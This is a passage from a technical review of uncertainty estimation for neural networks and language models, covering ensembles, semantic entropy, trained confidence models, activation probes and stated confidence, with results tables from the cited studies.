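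In one study, researchers trained ten Transformers for each of two translation tasks and six networks for speech recognition. To test error detection, they replaced the most uncertain outputs with reference answers and measured how fast the average quality rose, on a scale from 0 for random replacement to 100 for the best possible order. For English–German translation, the ensemble's length-normalised log probability of the output scored 45.8. Its average token entropy scored 28.1, and the best measure of disagreement between the models scored 28.9. The log probability was the simplest score, an output probability averaged over ten models, and it was the best at finding poor translations. It also led in speech recognition, though by less.

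The results were different when they used the scores to distinguish ordinary English sentences from inputs the English–German system was not built for. The AUROC here is the chance that an unsuitable input gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one:

| Unsuitable input | Total entropy | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| English words in random order | 0.827 | 0.965 |
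| French sentences | 0.217 | 0.796 |
| German sentences | 0.349 | 0.892 |

The system tended to copy French or German input word for word with high confidence, so total entropy was usually lower than for proper English input. But the ensemble members gave the copied words different enough probabilities that most of these cases could be detected with the disagreement measure.

### Sampling one language model

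Training even five large language models from scratch is too expensive for most developers. Asking one model the same question several times is cheaper, and the share of samples that match the most common answer can serve as a confidence score. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) traces this measure to self-consistency, a 2023 method. Semantic confidence is the same share calculated after grouping answers by meaning, and it is often calibrated in base models.

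With only ten samples, the share that give the same answer is a very rough estimate of the model's probability for that answer. If the model gives an answer a total probability of 0.90, all ten samples agree about a third of the time. The share also depends on the sampling temperature. When a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected share of the more likely answer from 0.7 to 0.84, even though the model has no new information.

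Sampling is useful when an answer can be worded in many ways or follows a chain of reasoning, because the softmax doesn't directly give the answer's total probability. For a multiple-choice question answered with one letter, the softmax gives that probability exactly, and sampling only approximates it. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes an apparent counterexample, in which a small Qwen model answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, yet produced D, A, B, D and C in five samples. A model with zero token entropy would write "D" every time under the same settings, so the two measurements probably used different ones, and the example is not good evidence that sampling reveals doubt missing from the token probabilities.

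### Semantic entropy

Agreement only counts the most common answer. If seven of ten samples name Paris, it makes no difference whether the other three all name Rome or name three different cities. Semantic entropy takes the whole distribution into account. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

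1. They sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1, leaving out very unlikely tokens.
2. They go through the answers one by one and compare each with the first answer in every existing group. If each of the two entails the other, given the question, the new answer joins the group. If it fits no group, it starts its own. GPT-3.5 judges entailment.
3. They add up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and take the entropy:

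$$SE = -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

where $C_i$ is a group of answers with the same meaning. If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace $P(C_i \mid x)$, and this worked about as well. With shares of 0.7 for Paris and 0.3 for Rome, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If the 0.3 is spread evenly over three cities, it is 0.94. By contrast, the three wordings of "Paris" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an ordinary entropy of 1.03 but a semantic entropy of zero.

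The method targets errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one attempt and G12D on the next. They tested six models on five sets of questions, with 400 test questions per set, and judged one extra answer, sampled at low temperature, as right or wrong. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations was:

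| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. At an AUROC of 0.79, it still ranks about one in five pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in the wrong order.

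A long text makes many claims, and two versions may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true.

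Semantic entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. One model gave the launch of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others. The entailment test put these in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the choice of entailment model and threshold can change the results significantly. Grouping also doesn't help when a question has many right answers. A model asked ten times to name a French city might give ten different ones, and the semantic entropy would be at its maximum even though every answer was correct.

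Semantic entropy, unlike agreement, is not a probability, so a developer has to fit a recalibration function on labelled data to use it as one. *LProp* (2026) does this with a sigmoid.

### Cheaper substitutes

By 2026 semantic entropy had become a standard baseline for new methods, many of which aim to reduce the computation it requires. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them can require up to 90 entailment checks, two for each pair. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extra sampling and the entailment checks as the tradeoff for a method that works on closed models.

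Some newer methods still sample multiple answers but use less compute to compare them. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, so it needs no entailment model. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) approximates the entropy without grouping, using the highest token probabilities in the sampled answers.

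Another approach is to predict the result of sampling without drawing any samples. *LProp* describes one such method, the semantic entropy probe, which learns to predict a question's semantic entropy. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* mentions another, CaTS, which trains a language model to predict its own agreement and uses the prediction to decide when to stop sampling. Both methods learn from a model's consistency, not its correctness, so even a perfect prediction would miss any error that sampling misses.

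It is also unclear how much sampling adds to a plain output probability. Farquhar and colleagues' main comparisons did not include the log probability of a single answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this score as very efficient and very good in practice when it is computed on the answer a model writes by always picking the likeliest token. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tokens instead of whole answers. This method improved on probability alone for all six models tested, but on some questions by only 0.01 or 0.02. A developer with token probabilities should therefore test the log probability of a single answer first, on questions from the intended use, and use sampling only if it ranks answers clearly better.

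### What an ensemble adds to sampling

Repeatedly sampling one language model estimates the entropy of a single member in the decomposition above. Measuring disagreement between members requires comparing several networks, because every sample from one model comes from the same weights. Suppose one model gives answer A a probability of 0.95, and a second model, trained separately, gives it 0.05 and prefers B. A hundred samples from the first model would contain A about 95 times. More samples would estimate the 0.95 more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal that the second model prefers B.

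An ensemble still splits an answer's probability among its different wordings. Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning adds those probabilities back together. A combined method samples answers from several models and groups them all by meaning.

The practical way to build an ensemble of language models is to use existing ones. *CoE* (2026) notes that several models can each have low semantic entropy while giving different answers, and proposes a measure that includes this disagreement. But existing models differ in quality, so a simple vote can reduce accuracy. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion weights about maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. A majority vote was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best single model, while a model trained on labelled examples to choose among the three answers was 4.6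 points more accurate. These figures are imprecise because there were only 200 test questions per subject, but they show why agreement between unequal models needs weighting.

### Errors that everyone shares

None of these methods can detect an error that every member or sample repeats. Suppose the members of an ensemble all agree on 70 of 100 questions, and they are right on 60 of those and give the same wrong answer on each of the other 10. Unanimous answers are then right about 86 percent of the time. If the shared errors come from the training data, adding members trained on the same data won't raise that figure.

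Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Every answer for a sequence from an unfamiliar class was wrong. Ensembles did best, but even they were right less than 65 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't address consistent errors, such as those learned from false statements in the training text. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch some of them, because a model might repeat a wrong answer while giving its tokens low probabilities. This seems unlikely to help much. If nearly all samples have the same meaning, the model gives that meaning a high total probability, and low token probabilities mostly reflect a choice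 between wordings. To find these errors, a developer needs information from outside the model, such as labels showing which of its past answers were wrong.

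## Confidence models trained to predict correctness

A confidence model uses labels to catch errors that ensembles and repeated sampling miss. It is a second model that learns from past answers, marked right or wrong, to predict whether the first model's next answer is correct. To build one, a developer

1. runs the first model on held-out questions,
2. marks each answer right or wrong, or grades it on a scale,
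3. records features of each answer, such as its output probability, its length or the network's internal activations, and
4. trains the second model to predict the mark from the features.

Platt scaling is the simplest confidence model of this kind, with the output probability as its only feature. A confidence model with more features can improve the ranking of predictions as well as their calibration.

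### Why the first model's training data will not do

The first model's training data are as unsuitable for training a confidence model as they are for recalibration. If an image classifier gets 99.9 percent of its 50,000 training images right but 90 percent of new images, it makes only 50 errors on the training images, while it would make about 1,000 on 10,000 held-out images. The confidence model would also learn the wrong relationship between its features and correctness, because an output probability of 0.99 almost always goes with a right answer on training images, partly because the classifier has memorised their labels, but goes with many wrong answers on new images.

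Holding images back from the classifier's training makes it less accurate. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 30,000 for the classifier, 10,000 for the confidence model and 10,000 for tuning. The classifier then got 90.4 percent of the test images right, compared with a reported 92.5 percent for the same design with the full training set. A pretrained language model loses less accuracy, because its confidence model can be trained on any graded questions from outside the language model's training data.

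Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, found a way to train a confidence model on the training set. Their model, ConfidNet, learns to predict the true-class probability, which is the output probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, rather than whether the classifier was right or wrong. If a classifier gives 0.5 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.2 to "fox", the target is 0.5 if the image shows a cat and 0.3 if it shows a dog.

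A true-class probability above 1/2 means the answer is right, since no other class can have more. With K classes, a value below 1/K means the answer is wrong, since some other class must have more. Values in between are ambiguous. With three classes, for example, a true-class probability of 0.4 means the answer is right if the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if one of them has 0.6.

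The true class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet has to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to it. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a follow-up paper, describes ConfidNet as a small network that takes the output of one of the classifier's late layers as input and ends in a logistic function. Making the network deeper did not help. Training minimises the squared error between its prediction and the target, which is the classifier's actual probability for the true class. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a thesis on the method, lists more direct alternatives, such as using targets of 0 and 1 or a loss that penalises ranking wrong answers above right ones.

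The true-class probability is a useful target because it varies even among right answers, so a confidence model can learn from a training set with few errors. Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet detected errors better than the output probability and Bayesian methods did. But the target hardly varies if the classifier has fitted its training set so closely that it gives nearly every correct label a probability near 1. ConfidNet's score also isn't the probability that the answer is right, so a user who needs that probability still has to recalibrate the score on held-out data.

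### A confidence model for a semantic parser

Dong and colleagues chose features for three possible causes of a wrong parse. One is that the parser is uncertain of its answer. To detect this, they ran it 30 times on the same question with dropout switched on, computed the probability of the original parse each time, and took the variance. They also computed the variance of each token's probability and kept the average and the maximum. In another version, they added Gaussian noise to the network's vectors instead of using dropout. They also included the output probability in this group, as the log probability, the lowest token probability and the perplexity.

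Another cause is that the question is unlike the training data. To measure this, they trained a small language model on the training questions and used the probability it gave to the new question. They also counted the unknown words in the new question.

Finally, the question may be ambiguous. "The flight is at 9 o'clock" can mean nine in the morning or nine in the evening, and the parser may assign similar probabilities to both readings. Dong and colleagues measured this uncertainty by the variance of the probabilities of the ten best parses, and by the entropy of the output, which they estimated from samples.

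They combined all these features with gradient-boosted trees. This method sums the outputs of many small decision trees (20 or 50 here), each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. A tree might check whether the dropout variance is above some threshold and, if not, whether the question contains an unknown word. Combining features helps because a single feature can be misleading. For example, a parse whose probability stays between 0 and 0.01 in all 30 passes has a variance of at most 0.000025. That low variance looks like certainty, but it is low only because the parse is improbable.

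A logistic function turns the sum of the trees into a score s between 0 and 1. The target y is the F1 score of the parse, and the loss is the log loss with a graded label:

$$-\sum \bigl[\, y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s) \,\bigr]$$

For parses with the same features, this loss is lowest when s equals their average F1. If three such parses have F1 scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is lowest at s = 0.6. The confidence model therefore estimates a parse's expected F1 rather than the chance that the parse is entirely right.

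Dong and colleagues tested it on two datasets. IFTTT contains descriptions of automation rules, such as "turn android phone to full volume at 7am monday to friday", and the parser's F1 on it was 50.1 percent. DJANGO pairs English descriptions with single lines of Python code. There a parse had to match the reference exactly, so the grade was always 0 or 1, and the parser got 53.7 percent right. These are the Spearman correlations between confidence and F1:

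| Confidence score | IFTTT | DJANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.477 | 0.694 |
| Confidence model, all features | 0.625 | 0.793 |
| Without model uncertainty | 0.595 | 0.759 |
| Without data uncertainty | 0.610 | 0.787 |
| Without input uncertainty | 0.608 | 0.785 |

The confidence model ranked parses clearly better than the output probability on both datasets. Removing the features for model uncertainty, which included dropout, noise and every form of the output probability, did the most harm, but it lowered performance by only about 0.03. The remaining features can substitute for them because the entropy and the spread of the ten best parses are closely correlated with the output probability (0.80 and 0.88 on IFTTT). The features for unfamiliar questions mattered least, which Dong and colleagues attribute to most of the test questions resembling the training data.

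### How much the trees added

Dong and colleagues also list the correlation of each feature with F1 when used alone, and these numbers make the trained model look less impressive:

| Single feature | IFTTT | DJANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Variance under Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Variance under dropout | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Entropy | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Output probability | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Spread of the ten best parses | 0.49 | 0.70 |
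| Perplexity | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the question | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Unknown words | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Noise alone reached a correlation of 0.78 on DJANGO, close to the full model's 0.793, and it requires no labels. On IFTTT the trees added more, raising the correlation from 0.59 to 0.625. So most of the improvement over the output probability came from running the parser many times, and less from learning on labelled parses.

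The output probability's correlation is also higher in this list than in the main comparison, at 0.52 instead of 0.477 on IFTTT and 0.73 instead of 0.694 on DJANGO. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Taking the logarithm can't be the reason, because it doesn't change the order of the parses. The two sets of figures may come from different examples. Against the higher values, the confidence model's advantage shrinks from 0.148 to about 0.105 on IFTTT and from 0.099 to about 0.063 on DJANGO.

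The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one that motivated it, because the output probability was a fairly good indicator of which parses were right, especially on DJANGO, and the confidence model used it as a feature. Spearman's correlation measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether either score was calibrated.

Dong and colleagues also use the same measurements to show the user which words of a question cause the model's uncertainty. They pass the variance of each output token back through the network, layer by layer, dividing it among the units in proportion to their contribution, until it reaches the input words. To check the result, they added noise to one input word at a time and recorded which words made the output vary most. On both datasets, 79 percent of the method's top four words were also in the top four of this check. When words were ranked by the parser's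 attention weights instead, the overlap was 74 percent on IFTTT and 68 percent on DJANGO. Some of this agreement is chance, since two random choices of four words from an eight-word question overlap by half on average.

### Voice assistants, translation and speech

In *Towards Better Confidence Estimation for Neural Models*, Thanvantri Vasudevan, Sethy and Roshan Ghias applied a similar method to requests made to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They trained several networks for each task and measured how far each network's prediction was from the average. They also used the gradient, which shows how much the weights would change if the network were trained with its own answer as the correct label. The change is small when the output probability is close to 1.

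They fitted boosted trees to these features and the output probability, using development data. The correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.65 to 0.78 for recognising what a user wants, and from 0.43 to 0.54 for rewriting requests that had failed. Trees trained without the ensemble and gradient features did no better than the output probability. As the parser results also showed, a confidence model needs new information about each answer, not just a flexible way to combine old information.

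Researchers in machine translation were estimating confidence long before neural parsers existed, and Dong and colleagues cite work from 2004. Niehues and Pham point out that annotations apply only to the output of one particular system, so they did without labels and measured how much a sentence differs from the training data. They trained a small network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the translation system's internal states. It reconstructs familiar states better than unusual ones, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar sentence. In translation, however, the output probability was better at identifying the worst tenth of the sentences. In speech recognition, where each word is clearly right or wrong, their methods could find 60 percent of the errors in 20 percent of the data.

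### Reading the activations

A network's last layer reduces thousands of activations to one logit for each class or token. Two inputs can have the same logits but quite different activations, so a confidence model that takes the activations as input can use information that the logits lack.

Chen and colleagues attached a linear classifier, called a probe, to each of 17 points between the layers of an image classifier. Each probe predicts the class of the image from the activations at that point. The confidence model receives the predictions of all the probes, 170 numbers per image, and predicts whether the classifier's final answer is right. If the earlier layers favour "dog" and the last one "cat", the answer may deserve less trust. The AUROC on test images from CIFAR-10 was:

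| Confidence score | Clean training labels | 30 percent wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Boosted trees on the final probabilities | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees on all probes | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The probes helped a great deal when Chen and colleagues gave 30 percent of the training images a random wrong label, but added nothing when the labels were clean. The last layers may have partly memorised the wrong labels, while earlier layers still reflected what the images looked like. The confidence model had also learned from wrong labels, but it still ranked the correctly labelled test images well.

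For language models, researchers usually train a single probe to predict correctness directly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this before the model had written any of its answer. They recorded the activations h at the last token of each question and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. With μ₁ and μ₀ for these two averages, the score is

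$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\bigl(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_0)\bigr)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

which measures how far h lies towards the "correct" average. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for six models with 7 to 70 billion weights was between 0.73 and 0.83. Early layers gave poor results, and the best layer usually lay between the middle and the end. As few as 160 labelled questions were enough for a useful probe, and 2,560 did as well as 48,540. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores, even though the probe had learned from them only as wrong answers.

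Later probes reached similar or higher values on other tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests before the model had begun to write it. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for predictions based on prompt length, but the experiment used only 444 programming tasks. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that the Brier score of such a probe improved from 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. The larger model's activations may not be more informative, because a score that gave every answer the average accuracy would improve by about as much if accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent.

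### Training the language model to judge answers

A language model can also serve as its own confidence model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, with and without further training, using base models with up to 52 billion weights.

P(True), the version without training, is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it judges an answer it sampled. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Twenty examples made it fairly well calibrated, but did less to improve how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and long maths solutions than for short answers.

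The trained version, P(IK), short for "I know", predicts whether the model can answer a question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know", so a prediction of 2/3 gave the lowest log loss. They added an output to the language model and trained the whole network on these labels. On new questions from TriviaQA, the predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

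*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of a language model must be retrained to predict whether its answers are correct. The researchers graded about 20,000 answers from six Llama 2 and Mistral models and compared three designs. The first is a small network that reads the last layer of the unchanged model. The second also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weight matrices. The third uses LoRA, asks the model whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of "yes".

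Kapoor and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the unchanged model's internal features beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When they removed the options and let the models answer freely, good results required both fine-tuning with LoRA and a prompt asking whether the answer was correct. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

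Retraining can harm the confidence model as well. LoRA has enough capacity to overfit, so Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from the original model's. The penalty reduced the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, while the AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

In a small study, 181 people saw a model's answers to exam questions, each with a confidence score. They relied on the answers more when a score from the trained confidence model was high, but paid little attention to scores that were random numbers. The trained confidence model's scores helped the weakest participants most and had little effect on average accuracy.

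### Judging the question or the answer

A confidence model can do fairly well without checking the answer. If a language model gets most questions about capitals right and most questions about birth years wrong, the confidence model only needs to recognise the type of question. To test how well this works, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the questions could explain the labels. The resulting confidence model was as good as the small network that reads the unchanged language model, but much worse than one trained on the original answers. So the best confidence models do learn something about how answers relate to questions.

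It is less clear whether a model has special access to its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models with different training data and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite in one case, where Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did. They also fitted a classifier to general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain no information about the answering model's internal state. It performed about as well as their small network that used the model's last layer.

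People who use a closed model through an online service can't see its activations, but they can train an open model to predict whether its answers are correct, provided they have graded examples. However, a confidence model that mainly detects how hard a question is will give nearly the same score to every answer to that question, so it can't help users choose between them.

### What activations add to the output

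Many papers on probes compare them with weak baselines, such as the length of the prompt. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a stronger baseline. They trained a confidence model on everything visible from outside the language model, including the prompt and answer text, token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they added a probe's score as a feature and measured how much the AUROC rose.

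They tested a Qwen and a Llama model on two cybersecurity tasks. When the models had to recall the identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, adding the probe's score raised the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the confidence model could also read the full response. Probes used alone were stronger on the recall task, but the outside features already scored near the maximum there, which left little room for improvement.

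A probe may still take less compute, because its activations come from a single run of the model, while measuring agreement between samples requires many runs. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that combining activations with output probabilities or entropy reliably improved on either kind of feature alone.

Activations may be more useful early in the reasoning, when there is little text to judge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined answers after the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated a result. A probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text and 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. A fine-tuned language model given the same text was a stronger baseline, and the paper concludes that activations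 do not outperform every text-based predictor.

A probe may be unnecessary if the only goal is calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on the activations of models solving maths problems. On familiar problems, recalibrating the confidence the models stated in words could give a lower ECE than the probes. The probes were better at ranking answers and handling unfamiliar problems.

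### Confidence on new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues tested how well P(IK) carries over to tasks it was not trained on. They trained one version only on TriviaQA, and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a set of passages with the last word missing. They trained neither version on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
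|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities were far off. Recalibrating it with some labelled arithmetic questions would probably correct most of the error. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to everything. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, and its ranking was also poor. Training on more tasks helped even on GSM8K, although the predictions there went from mostly too low to too high.

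In other respects, P(IK) responded sensibly to added information. It rose when the prompt included a document with the answer or a useful hint for a maths problem, although Kadavath and colleagues had trained it only on questions without such material.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a logistic regression on embeddings of the question text. They fitted both to TriviaQA and then tried them on other questions. These are the average AUROC values for the six models:

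| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text classifier did better on the questions it had learned from, but the probe generalised much better to other facts, so testing only on familiar questions would have favoured the wrong method. On GSM8K, neither did much better than guessing. This may be because a model's success on a word problem depends on the steps it writes after the question, which its activations at the end of the question do not yet contain.

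Srey and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, covering 19 kinds of features, five language models and seven sets of questions. On familiar questions, a linear probe on plain activations or attention weights was hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for good results. More complex networks helped only when the features were weak. On new tasks, every method lost accuracy, and complex networks usually lost more than linear ones. Plain activations also lost most of their advantage, while compact summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities or how much the activations vary from layer to layer, held up better.

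These results seem to contradict Kapoor and colleagues, who needed LoRA for open-ended questions. Different tests probably explain the discrepancy. Srey and colleagues' linear probes did well on questions from the dataset they were trained on, while Kapoor and colleagues tested on MMLU after training on a mixture of 16 other datasets. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a LoRA model trained on multiple-choice questions judged open-ended answers better than did a small network that was added to the unchanged model and trained on open-ended answers.

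In the hardest test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on short benchmark answers and applied them to single claims in long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. On average, the best probes did about as well as methods that need no training, including semantic entropy with five samples. But the ranking of the methods changed with the model and the subject, and some combinations were close to random guessing. A developer can therefore start with a ready-made probe, but needs labelled answers from the intended use to find out whether it works there.

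### Problems with the labels

A confidence model learns from the errors of the model it judges, and an accurate model makes few errors. If a model is right 99 percent of the time, 1,000 graded answers contain about ten errors, which is too few to learn what they have in common. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose questions of medium difficulty to get plenty of right and wrong answers, and Dong and colleagues' parser was wrong about half the time. Their results may therefore be better than they would be with a very accurate model. Having few errors also makes the measurements uncertain. The test after 48 tokens of reasoning included only 45 wrong answers, so the probe's advantage over surface features could plausibly have been anything from 0.13 to 0.37.

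One remedy is to collect harder questions, but this lowers the share of right answers and so changes the calibration. Suppose half of the graded answers are wrong, compared with 5 percent in actual use. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same in both sets, a confidence of 0.50 should become 0.95, because the odds of being right are 19 times as high in actual use. But errors on hard questions may look different from errors on easy ones, so the developer should recalibrate on a sample from real use.

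Updating the first model makes the labels obsolete, because an answer that was wrong may now be right. A direction in the old model's activations also may not mean anything in the new one. The developer can reuse the questions and reference answers, but has to run the new model on the questions, grade its answers and retrain the confidence model. A confidence model that reads only text can still run after an update, and Mistral's success at judging Llama's answers suggests that it may remain somewhat useful. The developer still has to recheck its calibration, because a better first model makes fewer errors on the same questions.

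The definition of "correct" can also be too loose. In the recall task of Li and colleagues, an answer counted as an error only if it contained an identifier that does not exist in the catalogue. A real but irrelevant attack technique therefore counted as correct, so high confidence in this task means that the identifier exists, not that it answers the question. For the Qwen model, the identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.98. On DJANGO, the definition can be too strict, because a line of code that does the right thing in a different way counts as wrong.

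Automatic grading creates similar problems when answers vary in wording. Srey and colleagues trained probes on labels from a measure of word overlap, a model that scores whether two texts agree, and a language model acting as a judge. The probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC. Even these labels contain mistakes, which the confidence model learns to reproduce.

When a small language model can pass questions to a larger, more expensive one, it can be better to predict whether passing a question on would help than whether the small model is correct. If both models would fail, passing the question on wastes money. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) therefore labelled a question as worth passing on only if the small model was wrong and the large one was right. Their confidence model uses the small model's intermediate layers and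 an estimate of the large model's confidence, which a third, very small model makes from the question alone. It reduced the number of questions passed on by up to 42.5 percent.

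## Asking or training a language model to state its confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. This requires no labelled data, no access to the network's internals and no repeated sampling, so it works with any model that can follow instructions.

Many commercial models offer few alternatives to asking for a stated confidence, because their providers often withhold token probabilities, as *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could not get usable probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek's models, and for GPT-4o they received probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. Even with full access, no single token probability in a long answer corresponds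 to the probability that the answer is correct.

### A number the model writes

For each multiple-choice question, ffrench-Constant and colleagues add a prompt asking the model to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The model returns a letter and a number.

A language model asked for its confidence generates the number one token at a time, like the rest of its text. It might give the letter "B" a probability of 0.97 and then write "70", because 70 is a likely number to follow that kind of reasoning. Nothing copies the 0.97 into the text, so a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. They add that the stated number is sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

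Models also tend to state round numbers, as people do. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91 percent of the confidence levels stated by models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the token probabilities they recorded were. Rounding gives many answers the same score, so a user can't rank them against each other.

### Comparisons with other scores

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence could be better than its origin suggests. Post-training often makes a model's probabilities overconfident, and they wanted to know whether its stated numbers had the same fault. They tested five assistants of the time on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Since many of the models didn't reveal token probabilities, they estimated the probability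 of an answer from its share of ten samples. In a further variant, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the likeliest guess counted as its answer. These are the ECE values for two of the models:

| Model and score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, share of samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
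| Claude 1, share of samples | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Claude 1, stated | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1, stated with four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

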